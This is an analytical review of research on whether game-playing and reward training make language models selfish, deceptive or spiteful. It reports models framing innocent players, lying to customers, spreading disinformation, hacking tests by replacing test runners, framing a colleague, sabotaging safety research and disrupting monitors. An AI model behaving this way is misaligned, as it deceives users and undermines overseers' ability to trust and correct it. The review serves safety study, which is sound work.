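Researchers could adapt the cheese experiment to A and B. They would collect pairs of moments in which A can expect the same number of apples but B is doing well in one and badly in the other. Rich fields would provide many such pairs, because A's harvest there doesn't depend on B. If some channels differed consistently within the pairs, A's network would be representing how well B is doing separately from how well A is doing. The researchers could then copy those channels from one moment to the other and see whether A became more or less likely to fire.

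If A stopped firing after the copying, the edit might only have made B appear to be frozen already, just as subtracting cheese activity seemed to hide the cheese. A better test would edit only the network's prediction of what a shot will do to B, not its representation of B's current state. If A fired more when the network predicted a larger loss for B, and A's expected apples stayed the same, B's loss would be affecting A's choices directly. This experiment is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, because any change in B's expected score also changes A's.

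## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on games

Unlike the small networks, a language model already has ideas about revenge, sportsmanship and cheating before it plays any games, and rewarding it for beating opponents could strengthen any of them. Several teams have trained language models on social dilemmas, hidden-role games and board games, and some then tested the models on other tasks. Some behaviours carried over to those tasks, including selfishness and a subtler style of lying. No team reported a model that had come to hurt others as an end in itself, but very few of the tests could have detected one.

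### Selfishness after the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both get 3 points if both cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earns a player 2 more points and leaves the partner with 3 fewer, so the reward is harm-contingent. In the iterated version, the players repeat this choice over many rounds.

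Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), used reinforcement learning to maximise a language model's payoff in the iterated game against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. On three other tests, the trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original. In the first, the Dictator Game, a player divides a sum with someone who has no say. The second, Social Value Orientation, uses a series of choices about how to split points to measure how much weight a person gives to others' welfare relative to their own (*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, 2026). The third, the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, asks people to describe themselves and scores rivalry separately from a desire for admiration.

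This counts against the strictest form of the context reply, because the reward covered one game and behaviour changed in tasks with different rules. But selfishness is different from spite, and the three tests vary in how well they distinguish them. The Dictator Game can't distinguish them, because every coin the player keeps is a coin the other person doesn't get, so a selfish player and a spiteful one both keep everything. The questionnaire has direct questions about rivalry, but it records only how a model describes itself. A model that has learned to defect might call itself competitive without ever accepting a loss to hurt anyone.

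Social Value Orientation is more informative. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) represents a player's orientation as an angle on a circle, with the player's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis. At 45° the player cares about others as much as itself, at 0° it ignores them, and below 0° it prefers them to get less. Angles between −12.04° and 22.45° count as individualistic, and angles below −12.04° count as competitive.

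The individualistic band includes mild spite as well as selfishness. A model that moved from 35° to 5° would have become more selfish without any wish to hurt anyone, which is the kind of shift the word "individualistic" suggests. But the band extends down to −12.04°. A player that values another's points at a fraction *a* of its own prefers the angle whose tangent is *a*, and the tangent of −12.04° is −0.21. A model could therefore treat each point another player gains as a loss of about a fifth of a point and still fall in the individualistic band.

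It's also unclear how far the selfishness would extend beyond games. The Dictator Game and Social Value Orientation are both short tasks about dividing money or points. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios makes models more self-interested. Averaged over 14 models, the share of choices matching the selfish equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share that were best for the group fell by 10.6. Jiao and colleagues' comparison with the original model shows that the numbers alone didn't cause the change. But the training may have taught the model to be selfish when a task includes numbers, and the same model might be as considerate as before when planning a hospital's shifts.

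*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the moves being labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect". The experimenters replaced these labels with "Circle" and "Square". A model trained with the usual labels might therefore learn something about the word "defect" as well as about taking points from a partner.

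In another experiment on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers rewarded language-model agents for moral behavior, basing some rewards on the action itself and others on its consequences for everyone. This training could undo a selfish strategy that an agent had already learned, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. The toy model predicted that training could work in both directions, since harmlessness spread in it as easily as harm did.

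### Greed and retaliation

The opponent in Jiao and colleagues' study was cooperative, which made defecting unusually attractive. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) let both sides learn, training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B, and on two bargaining games. They used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that scores each attempt against the average of similar attempts. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game.

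The trained agents were greedy in Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game in which two players divide ten coins. In each round, one player, chosen at random with equal probability, values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. If the player who values the coins more always gets them all, each player averages 50 points a round. If both demand all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so the average falls to 27.5. The trained agents told each other honestly how much they valued the coins, then both demanded all of them.

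A player who values the coins at 1 gains 5 points by making this demand, while its partner loses 50. It would not make the demand if it valued its partner's points at more than a tenth of its own, so after training the players showed little sign of even that much concern. But a selfish player and a spiteful one would both make this demand, because the player always gains something from it.

The models' honesty about their coins did not last against a more trusting opponent. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct against GPT-5 nano, whose weights stayed fixed, and after about 150 training steps Qwen began to exploit its opponent. It sometimes misstated its position and then proposed a split that favoured itself, which GPT-5 nano accepted. The team could afford only one such run, but the contrast suggests that the models learned to deceive when they could gain from it, since a lie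 gains little against an opponent that will demand every coin anyway.

#### Training a model to retaliate

To prevent greedy play, the team used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. Leaving out two constants that discount and scale the terms, it scores an action as

A₁ + A₂ × P

where A₁ is the action's advantage for the agent, A₂ is the advantage for its partner, and P is the total of the agent's own earlier advantages. Suppose an action makes no difference to the agent but costs the partner 3 points relative to average. If the agent has done well so far, with P = 2, the action scores −6, and training makes it less likely. If the agent has done badly, with P = −2, the same action scores +6. The method therefore rewards an agent for hurting a partner after things have gone badly for it.

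The agents learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying the other player's last move. This worked well as a deterrent, since a new agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to beat them learned to cooperate instead. Agents trained only to increase the two players' total reward did very well with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them.

Still, among these studies, this is the clearest case of a training rule that rewards harm itself, though only under certain conditions. In the second bargaining game, the Advantage Alignment agents came close to the endless punishment that worries Macé and colleagues, because a single greedy move could lead them to defect permanently. They may have learned only a tactic for that game. An informative test would have a stranger cheat the agent once and leave, then let the agent give up some of its own reward to punish someone else.

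*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains models to influence other players, both to exploit them in games such as Chicken and to reach better joint outcomes in games such as the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating. So training a model to influence others doesn't by itself determine whether they end up better or worse off.

### Hidden-role games and honesty outside them

In hidden-role games, a few players secretly work against the rest. In Werewolves, two werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the surviving players speak and vote to execute a suspect. The werewolves benefit whenever the group executes an innocent player, so the game rewards them for false accusations.

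He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two similar games. They first trained it to imitate winning turns by stronger models, then used GRPO to train it against one of them, Gemma-3-27B, with a reward based on whether it won or lost. After 180 training steps, its win rate had risen from 57% to 81% on these games and from 40% to 54% on three hidden-role games it had not trained on.

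For each starting position, the team had the model play eight games and scored each game relative to the other seven. If the model won two of the eight, every turn in those two games got a score of about 1.73, and every turn in the six losses got about −0.58. A false accusation in a winning game therefore got the same credit as a polite greeting in that game. Accusations become more common under this scheme only if they appear more often in wins than in losses, or if they tend to occur alongside something else that does.

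He and colleagues measured how the model deceived other players in all six games, including the three it hadn't trained on. They also tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an AI assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product's faulty zipper.

| | Before training | After imitation | 180 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In games: frames a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
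| In games: states a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| AI-LieDar: outright falsification | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| AI-LieDar: partial lie | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| AI-LieDar: truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |

When the model played on the hidden side, the share of its speeches that framed another player rose from 22% after imitation training to 40% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning, while flat falsehoods became rarer. He et al. explain that other players can check a false claim against the record of the game but can't refute an accusation that way.

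The model also seems to have come to favor partial lies over outright falsehoods in the assistant dialogues. Between imitation training and step 240 of reinforcement learning, outright falsification fell by 15.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5), while partial lies, which conceal or equivocate, rose by 18. The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly, so the model deceived people about as often as before. A tactic that worked in the games had apparently spread to a task with no opponents or votes, which again counts against the strict claim that the behavior is confined to the game context.

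Part of the shift may come from a judge mistaking silence for concealment, since the reinforcement-trained model failed to do anything on about 4% of its turns in AI-LieDar, compared with 0.1% after imitation. Falsification fell from 62% to 47% while the model was copying stronger ones, before it received any reward, so that drop isn't evidence about what reward does. AI-LieDar also measures lies that serve a purpose, and a seller who hides a faulty zipper to make a sale needn't want the customer to suffer.

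#### A skill that depended on the opponent

The hidden side's new skill generalized much less than its style of lying. Its win rate against Gemma-3-27B, pooled over the six games, rose from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4% after 180 steps, but it stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced. The majority side, which has to find the hidden players, improved against both opponents, and its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B rose from 40.8% to 57.2%.

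A lower win rate against new opponents would not show that harmful tactics stay tied to the training opponent, because a win rate measures whether a deception works, not how often the model tries it. A model could frame innocent players as readily with new opponents but persuade fewer of them. The number of attempts may matter more for safety, since a clumsy attempt to ruin someone can still do damage.

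Longer training then made the model worse at harmful roles in unfamiliar games. In Resistance, which wasn't among its training games, spies can secretly sabotage missions. The model's spies did so 64% of the time after imitation training, 98% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning and 60% after 240, a decline that He and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Marty and colleagues' compression account predicts a similar pattern, in which broad rules can give way to narrow ones if training on the same games continues long enough. Yet spies are supposed to sabotage missions, so these results are better evidence of the model's competence than of malice.

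Framing kept rising over those last 60 steps, even though the hidden side's win rate against Gemma-3-27B fell to 63.9%. Most of the lost wins came from other mistakes in unfamiliar games, such as failing to sabotage, and framing might have helped as much as before without those mistakes. The rise could be an early sign that the model was framing more often than was useful, but the drop in win rate doesn't establish this.

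#### When winning teaches little

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had much less success with the same kind of reward. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, they trained one player at a time in six games, giving it 1 point if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then dropped to about 0.38. The signal may have been clearer for He and colleagues because they began with imitation and compared several plays of the same position.

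The results improved when Zhang and colleagues rewarded specific skills. In Avalon, another hidden-role game, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying each player's side rose from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to steer other players' votes when rewarded directly for doing so.

The argument for general harm-seeking depends on a model representing how others are doing. These models did learn to track what others know and intend, though they could also use that knowledge to help people. If winning is too noisy a reward to teach good play, it probably wouldn't teach malice well either. The greater risk is that a developer might respond to the noise by rewarding successful manipulation directly. The model would learn much faster from that reward, and it would learn to manipulate people.

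### From tic-tac-toe to Hanabi and mathematics

Competitive training can also produce useful changes outside the game, and these are sometimes cited as a sign that the training is benign. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Qwen3-4B by self-play on a simple form of poker, tic-tac-toe and Mini Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and both get a point when either plays a card correctly. The version trained only on tic-tac-toe also steadily improved at Mini Hanabi.

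Even if winning at tic-tac-toe had taught the model to want its partner to fail, it might not have got worse at Hanabi. Both Hanabi players get the same score S, so a player that counts each of its partner's points as *w* points lost is trying to maximise S − *w*S, or (1 − *w*)S. If *w* is below 1, it does best by making S as large as possible. A fully cooperative game therefore can't be used to detect mild spite, and neither can a zero-sum game. The Hanabi result only rules out a player that cares more about its partner's failure than its own success.

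Yuan and colleagues suggest that tic-tac-toe teaches general skills such as planning over several turns, but the improvement could also come from learning to give short answers with valid moves, which would probably raise a model's score in any game. Their training deducted 10 points for an invalid move, more than a player could earn by winning, and discouraged long answers.

Their other results suggest that the structure of a task affects what transfers. The team placed the models in groups that answered mathematics and science questions together. Models trained on competitive games did best in a system where agents debate each other, and the one trained on Hanabi did best in a system where agents collaborate. The tic-tac-toe model raised the debating system's average score from 72.5% to 75.0%. If a tendency to harm transferred in the same way, it would be more likely to appear in negotiations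 and debates than in solitary work.

*SPIRAL* trained models on tic-tac-toe, poker and a negotiation game, and examined which reasoning habits spread from the games to mathematics. It used GPT-4.1 to label these habits in 290 game records and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions, and looked for patterns in 35% of the records and 45% of the solutions. They calculated expected values, weighing each outcome by its probability, in 78% of the records but only 28% of the solutions.

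The choice of mathematics problems may largely explain why expected-value reasoning appeared to transfer much less than case analysis. Algebra seldom calls for expected values, which poker requires constantly. If only 28% of the problems suited the method, then using it in 28% of them would be complete transfer. A better measure is how much more often the model uses a habit in mathematics after training than before. Likewise, a model that had learned to enjoy hurting others might rarely do so in office work because it rarely had the chance.

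The choice of opponent can distort measurements of transfer as much as the choice of task can. In *SPIRAL*'s tests on a dice game that none of the models had trained on, the model trained only on a negotiation game won 1.1% of its games against models trained on the other two games. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 98.6%, up from 0.2% before any training.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that models trained to win over an audience became less honest. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. In the basic method, El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. This is equivalent to a policy-gradient update that scores the winning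 message 1 and the losing one 0, except that they trained once on a fixed set of messages and didn't keep generating new ones. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

Misconduct increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. With the second method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 189%. Other changes were smaller. For example, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

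El and Zou measured misconduct in the task they had trained, so their experiment doesn't show that competition corrupts a model's character. A model trained to sell products wrote pitches for 1,024 new products in the same category, and some of the pitches misrepresented the products. If false claims had helped it win during training, the model was doing what it had been rewarded for. To show that the misconduct transfers to other tasks, El and Zou would have had to test the sales model on something that training hadn't rewarded, such as giving medical advice or dividing money with a stranger.

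The sales task is also a poor test of our question because a misleading pitch harms the customer, not the opponent. The rival pitch is another message from the same model, and it loses whether or not the winning pitch is honest. The election task comes closer because its messages can attack the other side, though attacking opponents was still a way to win votes. With the basic method, the share of Qwen's messages that contained populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, and one message written after training denounced "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution".

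Models can also misbehave in competition without special training on it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and Petersson, 2026) studied 13 leading models that ran competing vending businesses through a simulated year. The main classifier labelled 12.6% of 2,583 emails between the agents as misaligned. More capable models were no more likely to exploit weaker ones, and the misconduct was associated with scarcity and with how the other party behaved. To tell whether training on competition makes a model misbehave in a market, researchers therefore need to know how it behaved there before the training.

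### Paying to hurt someone

None of these teams reported whether game training made a model more willing to give something up to hurt another player. Defecting, demanding every coin, framing innocent players and misleading customers could all bring the model a reward, so a merely selfish model would do them too.

Jiao and colleagues' study comes closest to testing this. In one form of the Social Value Orientation task, one item offers a range of options, from 100 points for the player and 50 for someone else down to 85 for the player and 15 for the other. A selfish player takes the 100 points. A player who picks the 85 gives up 15 points to reduce the other's total by 35, which makes sense only if they value each point the other loses at more than 15/35 (about 0.43) of a point of their own. A shift toward that end of the range would be better evidence of spite than a change in the task's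 overall angle, which averages this item with others where selfishness and spite look alike.

The money-burning game can detect weaker spite. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, each token a participant gave up destroyed five of the target's, so burning is worthwhile for anyone who values the target's loss of a token at more than a fifth of a token of their own. A participant could destroy a target's whole bonus of 100 tokens by giving up 20, half of what they could spend. A model could play the same game with almost no changes.

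Researchers have run similar tests on language models, but these models had no special training in games. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes eight models dividing points with an opponent. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score, which the paper calls spite. But the model's stated reason was its position relative to the opponent, so it may have been trying to finish ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the same option on every turn. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado also let models give up points to remove points from a partner or a third party.

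*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports the result that most complicates any future test. Four players could each put up to 20 tokens into a shared pot and then pay to punish one another. Human players usually punish those who contribute little, but language models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished generous players more. At 1.5 billion parameters, a player who contributed ten tokens more received about six more units of punishment. Where the pattern was strongest, it was already present in the first round, so it could not have been revenge for earlier punishment.

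The effect was weaker at 14 billion parameters, at about four units, so confusion about the rules may explain it better than malice. Most models trained on games are in the same size range, so if one of them paid to hurt a generous stranger, that alone would not show what the games had taught it. The experiment also has to include the model as it was before the games, and preferably a third copy trained for equally long on puzzles with no opponent, since any extra training might change how well a model follows the rules.

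Researchers could give the original and game-trained models a money-burning test in which the target has done nothing wrong and players are not ranked. This would cost little to run. If the original model burned tokens in 2% of trials and the game-trained model in 5%, about 600 separate trials with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

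## Language models rewarded for other misconduct

Researchers have studied the spread of bad conduct more thoroughly outside games. They have trained language models to write insecure code, give bad advice and cheat on programming tests, then checked how the models behaved elsewhere. These models had no opponent to hurt, so the experiments can't show that rewarding a model for beating opponents makes it spiteful. But the argument for general harm-seeking also assumes that narrow training in bad conduct strengthens a broader tendency, and the experiments do test that. Models trained to copy bad examples or rewarded for bad advice often misbehave more broadly, but results conflict for models rewarded for cheating.

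### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. Some of the harmful answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice.

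The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Most models that researchers have trained on games have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so a reassuring result from them might not hold for larger models.

Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause of the broad misalignment. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but in answers to users who had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone can't explain the change. The team suspects that the cause is the intent the answers seem to reveal.

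This looks like general harm-seeking in that the harmful answers brought the model no reward and the people asking had done nothing to provoke it. But giving bad advice required no sacrifice from the model, so we can't tell whether it would give anything up to hurt someone. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they found that the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. A model that sought harm in general should have complied with those requests, unless refusing was a separate habit that the training didn't change.

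This experiment also used imitation training rather than reinforcement learning. The model was trained to reproduce 6,000 bad answers and was never rewarded for its own. A full answer carries much more information than a reward, including hints about what sort of author would write it. So the result doesn't show that reward alone can produce a broad trait.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on code and on questions about health, law and car maintenance. Another model graded the answers and, in one version of the experiment, rewarded inaccurate ones. As training continued, the models rewarded for inaccuracy gave more malicious or illegal answers to unrelated questions. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had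 never had safety training.

Rewarding a model with a single number per answer can therefore be enough to make misbehaviour spread. Rewarding false health advice is also quite close to rewarding harm directly, since anyone who follows the advice may be worse off. It resembles giving agent A a point for every freeze.

### Cheating on programming tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, if a programming task counts as solved when the code passes automatic tests, a model can earn the reward by making the program exit before the tests run. Like freezing B, cheating leads to reward but is not itself rewarded.

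The best-known evidence that learning to cheat leads to other misconduct comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's real training. The model learned about the possible cheats either from its prompt or from artificial documents added to its earlier training, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Once it had learned to cheat, the model also misbehaved in tests that had nothing to do with passing coding tasks, where it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research.

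*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that in one arm of the experiment, where the prompt said cheating was acceptable, models still learned to cheat but didn't become misaligned more broadly. Rewarding cheating was therefore not enough to spread misbehaviour, which also depended on what the model took cheating to mean.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results in another model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training, and their misbehaviour scores rose as the cheating began. Scores showed no such rise in models that never learned to cheat, and models told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as the models that never learned to.

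#### A patchy reproduction

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four openly available models. Most of their training runs produced cheating, but the amount of broader misbehaviour varied widely between models, tests and repeated runs. After two copies of the smallest model, Olmo 7B, read the artificial documents and went through the same training, one framed a colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%. GPT-OSS 120b became less misaligned than its starting model in one setting.

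The framing test matters most for our question because it involves harming a particular person. In Jose and Stastny's version, the model works as a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. Golechha and colleagues' models had practised only cheating on coding tests, yet some became willing to frame an innocent person.

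Even so, the invented violation would give the model more money to manage and more influence, so a merely ambitious model would frame the manager too. To test for spite, researchers could change the emails to show that the board has already approved the expansion. A model that still framed the manager would have no obvious motive except harm or habit.

Framing a colleague also accounts for most of the misbehaviour in the worst of these runs. The copy of Olmo 7B that did so in 65% of trials misbehaved in 2.5%, 5.5% and 4% of trials on three other tests, so framing made up 84% of the total. Cheating did not cause all of the increase, because the comparison Olmo 7B model also began to misbehave more when it trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled.

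Golechha and colleagues also varied a penalty for moving too far from the original model's choice of words. With a high penalty, models often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly, then cheated. These models misbehaved less in other settings than models that reasoned openly about cheating. This fits the shaping account, because if a model isn't reasoning about cheating, training has less of that reasoning to strengthen. But the comparison involved few runs, and another team has since trained a model that planned its cheating openly and behaved well elsewhere.

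### Models that learned only to cheat

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b with reinforcement learning alone, without telling the models that cheats existed. Their tasks were also more varied than those of Golechha and colleagues, and they designed some so that no single trick would always work. GPT-OSS got around this by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before it began.

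The cheating spread to some new settings. Both models tried to cheat much more often than before on tasks they had never seen, including a test that lets a model cheat against the chess program Stockfish. In a task that limited how many processors the model could use, GPT-OSS found cheats that its trainers hadn't expected.

But neither model became broadly misaligned. On the questions that Betley and colleagues had used, the rate of bad answers stayed around 1%. On the six tests from the Anthropic study, scores were close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitoring system both before and after.

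Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke broader misconduct by adding prompts that condemned cheating as a clear sign of a broken, unsafe model. They reasoned that a model that kept cheating would learn to do what it considered wrong, and that this might spread. The models cheated less at first but soon resumed, and their behaviour on the broader tests hardly changed. They never mentioned the warning in their written reasoning. Because they had learned to cheat before the prompts were added, they may have ignored the warning rather than defied it. Condemning cheating from the start would be a harder test.

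#### A toolkit instead of a trait

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of cheating methods, such as reading the expected answers from a file, along with a mild tendency to use them. The models cheated well in tasks like the training ones but poorly in many others, where they often tried the first trick they thought of and then gave up. A general drive for reward should have made them cheat more wherever they could exploit a score. In a maze task, a model could have found the file that calculated its reward and seen how to exploit it. It rarely looked, but it succeeded when it did.

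We can use the same reasoning to look for general harm-seeking. An agent that has only learned particular attacks will use them when it recognises a suitable target, but one that seeks harm in general should also search for new ways to hurt others when those attacks aren't available. Watching what an agent does when it has no beam will therefore distinguish the two better than counting its attacks.

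The toolkit explanation supports the context reply, but it doesn't make the context very narrow. The models used their methods on new programming tasks and, less often, on tasks outside programming. A model with a toolkit for beating opponents might likewise use it in auctions, debates or negotiations, where it could do serious damage without wanting to hurt anyone.

#### Why the experiments disagree

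Wang and colleagues also studied a version of o3-mini that learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks.

| Experiment | Models | How they learned of the cheats | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Prompts or documents | Strong, across many tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts | Clear |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompts, documents or both | Inconsistent, mostly framing a colleague or disrupting a monitor |
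| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini | Found them in training | None on the main test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Found them in training | Essentially none |

The models that were told about the cheats misbehaved more broadly than the models that discovered them. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this may be because documents about reward hacking teach a model to group many different tricks as one kind of conduct, which it associates with bad characters. A model that stumbles on the tricks may treat each one as just a way to pass. If so, a model that learns to win by trial and error may be less likely to become malicious than one whose prompt describes its moves as ruthless or cruel. But five experiments that differ in many other ways can't isolate this cause.

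The choice of model may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples. Perhaps a model's starting character matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own answers. One reader of their work suggested that Anthropic's models behave more consistently across settings, so a change in one setting spreads to more of the others.

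Another possibility is that varied tasks prevent a broad trait from forming. A model trained on only three cheats might form a self-image as a cheater, while one trained on dozens might learn only the separate methods. Golechha and colleagues expected the opposite. They thought varied cheats would be harder to memorise and so would push a model towards a general habit of exploiting tasks, which might in turn affect its character. The toy model of competitive games also predicts that variety favours a shared feature. Yudelson and Ivanov's result counts against the idea that variety is enough to produce a broad trait, though the shared feature in their tasks could have been "make the tests pass", which does not involve malice.

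The researchers may also have trained the models too briefly or with poor settings. They had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and they discarded the end of the GPT-OSS run because the model had begun to produce random text in a small share of its answers. On the other hand, published results may exaggerate how often learning to cheat leads to wider misconduct. A commenter on their work said that several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment this way had failed.

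The o3-mini result shows the risk of relying on one test. The cheating model scored zero on Wang and colleagues' main measure, which tests for malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Yet it more often gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, and it was more willing to remove safety checks to make a system run faster.

### Characters the model already knows

Training a model to write insecure code can make it recommend crimes. The leading explanation is that models learn many characters from human text, including cruel and dishonest ones, and that training on bad conduct makes those characters more influential. A broad trait can then appear quickly because the model has already learned it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give a similar account of later training.

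Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, each active only occasionally. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after training on bad advice. They strengthened each one to see what it did, and kept the ten that affected misbehaviour most.

The most powerful of the ten features was usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the models trained on bad examples behave better. It became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the main test detected any misbehaviour. The team could therefore use it as an early warning, and it would be worth checking in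 a model trained to beat opponents.

#### What a rewarded action reveals

A rough calculation shows how this explanation applies to games. Suppose a model begins with 99% of its weight on a helpful character and 1% on a malicious one. The helpful character gives bad medical advice 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. If training adjusted these weights as a careful observer would adjust their beliefs, one bad answer would raise the malicious character's share to 34%, and two would raise it to 96%. Real training is messier, but the result depends mostly on the ratio between 50% and 1%.

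If a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters provide it, so the malicious character's share stays at 1%. This matches the comparison in which users asked for the security holes. Capturing a bishop is similar, because kind and cruel chess players both do it.

Choices in other games might reveal more about a player's character. Suppose training rewards a choice, such as demanding every coin from a partner, that a cruel player would make 90% of the time and a fair player 60% of the time. One such choice would barely change the cruel character's share, but ten, if each counted separately, would raise it from 1% to 37%.

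If training works by amplifying characters, strictly zero-sum games may be among the safest, because any competent players would make the same moves, whatever their character. The selection argument suggested that these games are the most dangerous. The riskier games would instead be those in which fair players often hold back and training rewards players who don't.

#### How cruel a character?

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, give some reason to think that language models have learned something close to a spiteful character. They studied narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, known together as the Dark Triad. Among 318 people, the main link between these traits was a tendency to feel inappropriate emotions about others, such as joy at their pain. The team then trained language models on items from personality questionnaires,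 and as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on other measures in ways that resembled that of antisocial people.

This was also imitation training, and a questionnaire describes a character much more directly than a game does. The result shows that a model can quickly take on a cruel character, but it doesn't show that winning games would cause this.

Wang and colleagues found that different training data produced different patterns of misbehaviour, so a single evil character is also too simple an explanation. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. A model trained on games might therefore show its own pattern, with more rivalry and deception but without generally trying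 to make people suffer.

Jose and Stastny's work suggests that a model's existing associations shape this pattern. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Llama then described cheating favorably, even when challenged, but when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. They also trained Llama on documents describing models that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then made Llama reason more in this way, although learning to cheat without the documents had not had this effect. Adding a new association was apparently easier than removing an old one.

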